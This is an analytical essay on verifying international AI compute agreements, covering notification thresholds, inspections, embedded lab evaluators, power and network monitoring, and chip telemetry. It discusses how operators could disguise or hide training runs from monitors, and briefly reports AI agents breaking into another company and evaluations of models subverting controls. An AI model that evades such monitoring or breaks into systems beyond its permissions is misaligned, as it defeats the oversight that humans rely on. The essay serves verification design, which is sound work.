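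Notice of a training run is useful only if it gives a rival time to respond. With 60 days' notice of a 66-day run, a rival would have about four months to ask questions, request a visit or prepare a response before training finished. If notice came the night before a ten-day run, officials might still be arranging a meeting when the run ended. An agreement between rivals would do better to set a minimum lead time than to copy the EU's deadline. As faster clusters shorten runs, more of the warning time has to come before training starts.

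Inspectors can also use a series of notices as a baseline. If Norland has announced that a site will be idle in June, heavy power use there that month needs an explanation. Governments use advance notice of military exercises in much the same way, since it makes unannounced troop movements stand out.

None of this ensures that a notice is accurate. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and had no independent technical means of checking those figures or finding runs that developers had left out. Cloud companies' billing records of chip types and hours offer a partial check on runs that use rented machines, and Ansari rates these records as usable now. However, they don't cover developers that own their chips, and one provider's records show little of a job split among several providers.

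Norland could also report ten runs accurately and carry out an eleventh in secret, and those reports might make the rival less suspicious. Wasil and colleagues list inspections of developers, with interviews and audits of training records, among the methods that could reveal an unauthorised run.

A notice is not evidence that a model is safe either. In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced of its time. But the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class, because in its view they manage the risk without eliminating it.

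### Better algorithms

Lawmakers set the notification threshold in FLOP mainly because a developer can estimate the figure before training and others can compare it with the developer's chips and electricity use. As algorithms improve, the figure becomes a less reliable guide to what the finished model can do, which is how Norland could keep to its cap and still speed up its AI development.

If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in two years. That is far below the American thresholds and barely above the European threshold of 10²⁵. About five weeks later, it would fall below the European threshold too.

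The threefold rate is uncertain. In 2024, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed for a set level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, matching the 10²⁶ FLOP model's performance would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. Across the interval, it would take between 3.6 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which could be well below the European threshold or well above it. Their data covered text-prediction tests from 2012 to 2023, so the estimate largely leaves out recent gains from training models to reason through problems.

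The rate may also depend on the size of the model. In 2025, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues reported in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain came from one change in model design, whose benefit grows with the amount of computing used. They found much slower progress for small models. If that pattern holds, advanced capabilities will not spread to small runs as quickly as a constant threefold rate implies. A drafter could reasonably plan for threefold a year, but shouldn't rely on that rate for a decade.

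### Training after the main run, and many small runs

Developers can also add a great deal to a model after the main training run. The Commission's guidelines cover much of this by treating later training by the same developer as part of the same model and counting the total computing used. That total includes the computing used to generate private training data, even for samples the developer throws away. If a company generates 100 worked answers and trains on the best ten, the computing used to generate all 100 counts.

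The duty to notify may then arise long after the main run has ended. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its main run in January, which is too little to require notice. In June it decides to spend another 3 × 10²⁴ on training the model to solve hard problems, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵ and triggers the duty to notify.

Distillation is a larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability at much lower cost. The guidelines don't count the computing used to train the large model toward the small model's total. The large model needs its own notice if it falls under the Act, but the small one may never reach the threshold.

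The guidelines also exclude exploratory research whose benefit comes from what people learn from it. This is understandable, because nobody could assign each failed experiment to a particular future model. Suppose Norland's engineers run 1,000 experiments of 10²³ FLOP each. On 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, the programme takes under ten months and uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as Norland's cap allows for a single model. No experiment comes near a threshold, yet the programme might produce an algorithm that makes the next large run several times cheaper. Splitting one large run among small sites is a different problem, because the total would still count and the developer would have to hide it.

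Some proposals would use a different trigger for this kind of work. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Such a rule could cover research that a FLOP threshold misses. But "using AI to develop AI" is much less clearly defined than crossing a compute threshold, and drafters would have to decide whether it includes an engineer asking a model to fix one line of code.

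### Revising the threshold

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can change them. The AI Act lets the Commission adjust its threshold to keep up with better algorithms and hardware, though Ansari points out that there is no automatic formula for doing so. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10²⁶ FLOP because the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

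Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the rule. The EU aims to cover the most advanced models of the day, which the Commission says is not a fixed level of capability. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances spares ordinary models. A treaty meant to keep a particular danger out of reach would have to lower its threshold as algorithms improve, or start well below the frontier, as Scher and colleagues do with their proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The number of notices would then grow quickly. Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and a lower threshold would cover many more.

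Revising a threshold also takes time. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a new definition of covered systems would need a joint resolution of Congress. Changing a treaty threshold would normally require the consent of the rival whose engineers benefit from the old one. Negotiators could avoid a dispute over each change by writing a schedule of reductions into the original text, but they would have to guess the rate of progress in advance.

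A threshold can also be combined with financial criteria. Anthropic's proposed framework, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These criteria spare small companies, and a domestic regulator can check them against company accounts. They would work badly between rival states, since a military laboratory may have no revenue and a secret budget.

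Capability tests work better as a supplement to a compute threshold than as a replacement for it. The Commission can already place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But before training, a developer can only forecast a model's test results from smaller runs, and a company that wanted to avoid giving notice would have an incentive to forecast low. Compute therefore remains the more practical trigger for advance notice. Tests can identify a capable model that needed less compute than the drafters expected, but usually after the best time for a warning has passed.

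## On-site inspection of data centres and developers

Norland's notice listed 16,000 H100s at a named data centre and a run from 1 March to about 6 May. The most direct way for a rival to check whether the chips are there is to send an inspector. How much the inspector learns depends partly on how much warning the host gets.

A *baseline inspection* takes place soon after a state submits its declaration and gives inspectors a first count to compare later ones with. *Routine inspections* follow on a schedule or up to a yearly quota, so the host can prepare for them. For a *short-notice inspection*, the inspectors name the site perhaps a day ahead. An operator would struggle to remove thousands of chips in a day without leaving traces, but could stop a job and delete its log in minutes. Short notice therefore protects the chip count better than it protects evidence of use. A party that suspects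 a breach can demand a *challenge inspection*, also at short notice and possibly at a site the host never declared.

With *continuous presence*, inspectors live beside the site. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, gives the example of thirty Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years. The Americans watched every truck that left the gate. Inspectors living beside a data centre could similarly count the chips going in and out, but they would learn little about the work the chips do, because it is sent in by cable.

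### Inside a data centre

Inspectors would start with the list of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that each state keep a registry of who owns its AI chips and where they are, and that inspectors confirm the presence of a random sample. Sampling greatly reduces the work. If Norland had secretly moved 5% of its 16,000 chips, inspectors who checked 60 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it had moved only 80 chips, the chance would be about 26%.

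Inspectors who start from the list and look for each chip on it can find missing chips but not extra ones. To find extra ones, they also have to pick racks at random and check that the chips in them appear on the list. Together, the two searches establish what is installed on the day of the visit, but not what the chips computed before then.

Next, the inspectors look for tampering. They might open a few machines, compare the boards with a reference unit and check that nobody has altered any security hardware. This gives them reason to believe that a chip is the model named on its label and that any built-in monitors still work. Some alterations are not visible, however. Certain chips, including the H100, hold a secret number called a private key that identifies them electronically. Someone who extracted the key could make another chip pass for the original, and Scher and Thiergart doubt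 that existing chips would withstand the most capable state attackers.

Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has removed chips since inspectors counted them. A seal is a tag or casing that is visibly damaged if someone opens it. If the seals are intact and the recording has no gaps, inspectors can conclude in June that the chips they counted in March never left. Neither device stops anyone from taking a chip, so an agreement also needs a response to a broken seal. Data centres routinely replace failed parts, so the parties would have to agree on who may open a sealed rack and how they record it. Scher and Thiergart suggest moving AI chips into a few buildings to simplify monitoring. Companies could still own and use their chips there.

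Inspectors use records to learn about past use. They aim to account for so many chip-hours that too few remain for a forbidden run. In 30 days, 16,000 chips provide about 11.5 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what 10.5 million of them were for, the other million could have supported about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, or 1.4% of Norland's cap. But if Norland had 50 sites with gaps of the same size, the unexplained chip-hours from two months would be enough to exceed the cap.

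The sum is accurate only if the records are. An operator could log a training run as customer use, so inspectors would compare the logs with invoices, electricity bills and earlier notices. To hide the run, the operator would have to make all of these agree.

Inspectors can interview staff to learn what the documents leave out, such as why a hall was closed for a week in April. They might question the technicians who replace parts and the engineers who assign jobs to chips, one at a time, and compare their answers. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for a wide range of claims, including claims about models and development practices that inspectors could not check by counting chips. Because each answer is only one person's account, it is mainly useful for deciding where to look next. Employees who expect to be punished for speaking candidly will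 probably not help inspectors.

### How many sites to visit

Suppose Norland declares 50 sites and is breaking its promise at two of them. If inspectors choose 10 sites at random, the probability that both of those sites are among the 40 they don't visit is 40/50 × 39/49, or about 64%. They therefore have about a 36% chance of visiting at least one.

Inspectors can visit a breaching site and still miss the breach, because they might arrive after the run has finished or accept a well-forged log. The last column of the table uses an assumed 50% chance that such a visit exposes the breach.

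| Random visits | Chance of visiting at least one breaching site | Chance of exposing a breach if each such visit succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 19% |
| 25 | 76% | 44% |
| 34 | 90% | 57% |
| 50 | 100% | 75% |

Even if inspectors visit every site, they have a one-in-four chance of finding nothing. The figures also assume that detection at one site is independent of detection at the other. If Norland used the same trick at both sites, and it either worked at both or failed at both, visiting all 50 sites would expose it only half the time. In that case, improving the inspections may be more useful than adding more of them.

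Repeated rounds of inspection help if the breach lasts. Three separate rounds of 10 random visits each would have about a 74% chance of including at least one of the two sites, but a ten-day training run could start and finish between rounds.

Inspectors can do much better than chance if they know which sites are large enough for the forbidden run. If only 12 of the 50 were, 10 visits among those 12 would have a 98% chance of including at least one of the two breaching sites. Norland could respond by splitting the run among small sites that the inspectors had stopped visiting. A sensible plan would therefore devote most visits to the large sites and the remainder to randomly chosen small ones. No plan for choosing among declared sites would cover an undeclared fifty-first site.

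### Inside a developer

A data centre's staff may not know what a training run is for. The people who do know work for the developer, and inspecting a developer involves more reading and much more judgement than inspecting a data centre.

The best recent example of such a visit was by invitation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

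For part of its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR compared Anthropic's public account with a private version and other internal data. It agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Comparing documents can establish whether a published account fits the evidence inside the company, but it can't reveal facts that the company never wrote down or chose not to hand over.

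Training records can show how large a run was and how quickly models improved. METR used them to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other companies. Inspectors verifying a pledge to "slow down" would face the same uncertainty, and even after 11 weeks inside a willing company they might be unable to tell whether the pace of progress had barely increased or nearly tripled.

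Inspectors could read a developer's training code to check, for example, whether it removes dangerous material from the training data or counts computation correctly. They would then have to confirm that this code produced the model, by matching it with logs and with copies of the model saved during training. Otherwise the company could show them a clean version that it never used. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR argued in October that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, as an employee studying similar questions.

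Before inspectors evaluate a model, they need to know that they have the right one. A company could offer a weaker model for testing and keep the stronger one for its own use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip where only code that both sides have approved can run. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the weights they test are the ones the company uses, without being able to copy them.

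Test results hold for the conditions of the test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is "very difficult to make sure that these results actually tell us much outside" those conditions. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, adds that they become less accurate when researchers test groups of models that act on their own instead of single models.

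Even tests that exactly resemble real use can miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. Ten thousand such tests would have about a 90% chance of missing it, while customers of a popular service would soon encounter it. So no visit by itself can show that a model is harmless. Inspectors can report which tests they ran, what the model did, and whether the company had described its own results honestly.

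Inspectors also have little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI for six days in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". If a treaty inspectorate relied on AI in this way, the most capable AI available to it might well be a product of the company under inspection.

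### Who does the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Their analysis is preliminary because they wrote it for a two-day research event in April 2026.

Treaties between two states almost always have the parties inspect each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues found this arrangement in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms in *Who Watches?*, which used the same database but counted 31 agreements. In treaties among many states, institutions carried out 47% of the mechanisms. About half of those institutions were new bodies created by the treaty, and the rest already existed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain that two states can manage visits to each other, but hundreds of mutual visits are hard to coordinate, and a neutral body's findings are harder to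 dismiss as political.

The association is strong, but the 99 mechanisms come from 33 treaties and were not chosen independently, since the same negotiators would have settled several at once. The counts also cover what the treaties provided for, not how well the inspections worked. If the United States and China made an agreement on AI by themselves, the precedent suggests that American and Chinese inspectors would visit each other's sites. Chennery and colleagues recommend something like this for the near term, with bilateral arrangements in which governments oversee laboratories while others prepare an international body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough.

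Challenge inspections are a strong argument for an institution. Chennery and colleagues report that institutions run only 21% of the mechanisms in the database but 9 of the 13 that deal with challenges. Thirteen cases are few, but states would understandably want a neutral party present after an accusation. A right to challenge is also of little use if no state invokes it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that formal challenges have historically gone unused when the suspected violator had a powerful patron, because the accusing state risks the patron's anger. They give no figures.

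They propose a new organisation modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has about 100 inspectors and experience of working with industry. The new organisation's first layer would be a global monitoring network that uses data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site when the network detected an anomaly or a state requested an inspection, and they would also visit the largest facilities routinely. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

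An automatic trigger removes the diplomatic obstacle but makes the false-alarm rate more important. If the network monitored 10,000 workloads a month and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would trigger 100 needless inspections a month, as many as the chemical weapons body has inspectors. Screeners would have to review the alarms first, and states would then pressure them instead. Negotiators could limit this pressure by agreeing in advance what counts as a trigger and publishing how many alarms the screeners dismiss.

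Recruiting inspectors would be hard too. International weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Arms control inspectorates have usually hired from fields with few private employers, but an AI inspectorate would compete with AI companies for the same people. The chemical weapons body also limits its staff to seven years, and it already loses expertise as a result.

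Governments could afford to close much of the pay gap. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, well below the $140 million estimated earlier for a single run at Norland's cap. The pay scales of international organisations are more likely to be the obstacle. Higher pay wouldn't stop inspectors from hoping for a job at a company they inspect, so the inspectorate would need a waiting period before staff could move there.

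Some experience from chemical weapons inspections transfers poorly to AI. Chemical inspectors can check whether a banned substance is present, and their procedures, which took effect in 1997, still largely work. AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, and to rewrite their procedures as models change every 6 to 24 months.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The closest thing AI has to a continuous presence of inspectors is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months. Amodei proposed the arrangement on 12 September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

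Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that the terms of access and reporting had not been settled. METR's study of Anthropic's research doesn't count towards the promise. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the study as separate work that had begun well before.

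OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research plans to have six people work within OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks from early December, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training. By late November, it wasn't publicly clear whether any embedded evaluator had started work at either company.

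The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the raw text of their reasoning. Transluce says this is not comparable to "employee-level" access. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, which outsiders have the least chance of testing. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

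Restrictions on conversations with employees may matter as much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

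Employees may hesitate to talk even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a treaty that relied on interviews would need to let inspectors choose which employees to question, meet them without a manager present, and check later whether they still had their jobs.

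Companies also influence what the public learns. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR could still say that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. Transluce will go further and publish which requests for access OpenAI refused.

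Another doubt concerns the financial ties between evaluators and the developers they assess. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing, equipment and workspace.

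These visits could still uncover serious problems, and OpenAI is willing to show outsiders unreleased models, which no US law currently requires. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the four projects concern how models behave and whether tests and safeguards would detect problems. None of them audits whether OpenAI kept a particular promise, such as a limit on the size of its training runs. A rival government would also have little reason to trust inspectors whom the host had approved one by one.

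### Powers in law

Since August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. It can do this itself or appoint independent experts, either when the developer's documents leave its compliance in doubt or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model, including the source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. The article doesn't mention visits to premises, so it gives the Commission a way to carry out the tests and code review of a developer visit, but not to count chips in a data centre.

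Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. Until the first ones take place, nobody can judge how deeply the auditors will look.

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI already require a company under inspection to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. The company must also give the inspectors technical help. The measures cover only services offered to the public. An explanation is weaker evidence than a test, but officials with access to the data can check the explanation against it.

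Domestic regulators hold all of these powers. If American officials wanted to know what Chinese inspectors had found in a company's training data, they would have to ask the Chinese government and trust its answer without being able to check it.

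## Remote monitoring of declared data centres

A rival government that cannot inspect Norland's companies whenever it likes could still leave instruments at their data centres. Suppose Norland promises that one site with 16,000 H100s only runs finished models and trains none. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, uses almost the same promise in its post *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* as an example of what such instruments could check.

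Any training at the site breaks the promise, so the verifier doesn't have to measure how large a run was. The promise is also so strict that Norland's engineers couldn't even adjust a model there to suit one customer. If Norland wanted to allow small training jobs, the verifier would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, which is much harder.

Training a model draws power differently from running it for customers. Working out how the parameters should change takes about twice as much computation as processing the text, so training needs roughly three times as much energy as use for the same amount of text. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results while their power use drops, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve customers do not share a cycle, because requests arrive at irregular times.

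### Power and other physical measurements

The verifier would attach its own meter to the power cables that supply the site and seal it against tampering. A program would then search the readings for the repeating pattern that training produces. The frequency of this pattern drifts in a real run because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, and hot or faulty chips slow down. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes.

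They tested the method only in simulation. At each simulated site, one main job, either training or serving customers, drew 90% of the power used for AI, while eight small training jobs ran in the background. From five minutes of readings, the program detected every main training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96% of them when it drifted most. A simpler search for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly. The small training jobs also ran at the sites that counted as compliant, so the result applies only to detecting a dominant training run, whereas Norland has ruled out any training at all.

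The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% at one reading a second, so an ordinary billing meter that records a total every quarter of an hour would be far too slow.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide training. Most attempts barely lowered detection. The most effective one escaped a full day of monitoring in 13% of runs, and nearly all of those runs would have escaped this test however long the verifier watched. But in experiments with a very small model, an operator disguising training needed about 93% more computing to get an equally good result. If the same were true of large models, Norland's 66-day run would take about 127 days, giving human sources and intelligence agencies more time to notice it.

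Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 openly available models, or did 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models absent from the examples it had learned from. Parameter updates were especially easy to recognise, because the chip then mostly moves data to and from memory and draws a quieter current.

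They then made 680 recordings of disguised training. In the hardest case, a program trained on other disguises detected 48% to 88% of it, depending on the model. An additional rule raised that to at least 98%. Disguise also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, and at the upper end a run would take more than three times as long.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current supplied to the same type of chip during its declared work, and set an alarm for anything that looked different. A verifier can build this monitor without examples of forbidden training. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes.

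The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms while the chip was busy, but half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour. The test also used one small model, whereas a commercial site would serve many models to customers whose demands change through the day.

The monitor's reliability depends on the recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of them, the monitor flagged that work every time, a mistake that a verifier would soon notice. Other faults in the recordings made the monitor miss hidden training without causing false alarms, so a lack of alarms doesn't show that the monitor is working. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and sometimes test the monitor with work that it knows to be training. The recordings also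 need to cover several days. In one check, a monitor built from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. Norland would probably have to let the verifier make new recordings whenever a company launched a very different model.

### Taps on network traffic

A current probe reveals little about the data a chip is handling, but a network tap copies data as it passes along a cable. If the verifier tapped the cables between Norland's chips, it would capture the data they exchange in every training cycle. Baker and colleagues list analysing this traffic as an unsolved research problem, since the analysis would have to show that the traffic came only from the declared work. The volume of traffic is another obstacle. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, expects that taps on internal cables would have to be phased in.

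Taps on the cables between a data centre and the outside world are much easier. Cankaya puts their initial cost at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre, or under $1 million for a site that cost $10 billion. He is also one of the authors of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the June 2026 design for recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster. The design relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can work out the data from the code alone. The check would go as follows:

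1. A device at the boundary of the site calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Norland receives a copy through a passive optical splitter, so it can confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
2. Norland stores the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them. If Norland has altered the data, the hashes no longer match.
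4. A secured computer examines the data without showing it to the verifier. It might confirm, for example, that an answer sent to a customer came from the declared model.

Random sampling works well even on enormous volumes of traffic, because the number of samples needed doesn't grow with the volume. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of including at least one of them.

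Taps at the site's boundary give only indirect evidence of whether Norland is keeping its promise. They don't reveal training inside the site, but they make it harder to use the trained model elsewhere, because a large model is a file of hundreds of gigabytes that would stand out among customers' questions and answers. If Norland kept the new model on site and used it to serve customers, its answers would differ from those of the declared model.

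The paper acknowledges that repeating an AI calculation often gives slightly different results, and that a checker that tolerates these differences could miss hidden data. In its worst-case estimate, a site with 200,000 chips could still send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped cables, which other security measures would have to ensure.

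### Re-running a sample of the declared work

The verifier can check that the site does the work it declares by repeating some of it. Norland would first commit to a record of each job, including the input, the model, the settings and the output. The verifier would then choose which jobs to repeat on a trusted computer. Because Norland wouldn't know the choice in advance, it couldn't prepare honest records for the chosen jobs alone.

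The slight differences between runs come from rounding. A chip rounds its result after each addition, so the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. That order varies with the hardware, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once. In a language model, a tiny difference may change a word and therefore the rest of the answer.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that accepts results within a small numerical tolerance and uses hashes to check that nobody has altered the stored data. The method covers training as well as inference, and divides the work into blocks that several protected machines can check at the same time.

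*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can exactly reproduce the output of Nvidia chips, without slowing the service, if the operator records details of the set-up, such as how many requests the chips processed together. The result excludes set-ups that use a type of function known as floating-point atomics. Exact matches would help close the gap in the tap design, because the verifier would no longer have to tolerate small differences. A verifier who checks a small random sample would need tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the site.

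Even a perfect match can't rule out undeclared work, so the verifier also has to compare the declared work with the site's total capacity.

Suppose Norland declares that customers kept all 16,000 chips busy throughout June, or about 11.5 million chip-hours. The verifier re-runs a sample of the declared work on the same type of chip and finds that the full workload should have taken only 80% of that time. About 2.3 million chip-hours remain unexplained, enough for a training run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Norland's engineers may simply have run the service inefficiently, but the verifier now has a specific figure to ask about. A power meter can show whether the chips were busy or idle in the unexplained hours. Total energy use alone sets only a weak limit on hidden computing, but according to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter once the verifier can re-run the declared work.

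### Records signed by the chip

Suitably designed chips can also keep records of their own work. When such a chip starts up, it checks that nobody has changed its basic software, a step known as secure boot. It then logs what it does and signs the log with its private key. The verifier uses the matching public key to confirm which chip produced the log and that nobody has edited it since.

The ideal log for checking Norland's promise would list every program the chip ran and include a daily hash of the model's weights. A complete log with unchanging hashes would mean that nobody had trained the model on that chip. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave less room for error than any external device. But they describe severe security problems, including suppliers whom one side doesn't trust, and warn that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

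Chips already report much simpler information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine standard readings, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, collected once a second. None of these readings reveals a model's weights or a customer's data. The tests covered nine Nvidia chip models and about 117 chip-hours of real work, on machines with up to eight chips.

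Their program identified training with 98.2% accuracy over the whole collection, and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Against the hardest disguises, when it had no examples of them, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, and the program detected at least 99.6% of it even in disguise. That is encouraging for Norland's promise, since a frontier model needs thousands of chips, though a group of eight is far smaller than a whole data centre.

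These results also assume that the readings are genuine. Norland's engineers control the software that collects them and could supply false ones. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need a protected way to read the chip, a signed channel to the verifier, and secure boot for the monitoring program. An external probe doesn't depend on the owner's software, but someone has to install and guard it.

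### Dealing with false alarms

The 1% false-alarm rate that Kimpson and colleagues report for their power meter applies to each five-minute stretch of readings, and there are 288 of those in a day. A compliant site would therefore set off nearly three false alarms a day, and 100 compliant sites would set off about 105,000 a year.

To avoid this, they tested a second method that accumulates evidence over a day and raises an alarm only when the total is strong. They set its false-alarm rate at 0.1% per site per day. If the verifier restarts the test every morning, 100 compliant sites would produce

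100 sites × 365 days × 0.001 = 36.5 false alarms a year.

In 2,000 simulated days of compliant work, the method produced three false alarms. That is consistent with the target rate of 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.44%, or 18 to 160 false alarms a year. Real sites might produce more false alarms than simulated ones.

If one of the 100 sites trained a model in secret and the meter detected it, about 37 of that year's 38 alarms would still be false. Officials who were used to dismissing alarms would probably dismiss the real one. A procedure for resolving alarms therefore matters as much as the quality of the meter.

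Suppose the meter at Norland's site raises an alarm on 9 June. Norland replies that a company was running a large set of test questions through a finished model. This is plausible because, as Kimpson and colleagues note, such bulk jobs may have a rhythm like training's. The verifier asks for the records of those hours, re-runs a sample, and checks whether the declared job would have kept the chips busy for that long. If the answers match and the job accounts for the time, the verifier closes the case and records the job as a known cause of alarms at that site. If records are missing or the job was too small, inspectors visit at short notice.

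For this to work, the agreement must specify how long Norland has to keep its records and how quickly it has to reply. A reply after six weeks would be of little use for a run that lasts nine. The workload is manageable. If each inquiry takes two people three days, 37 inquiries take 222 working days a year, about one full-time job.

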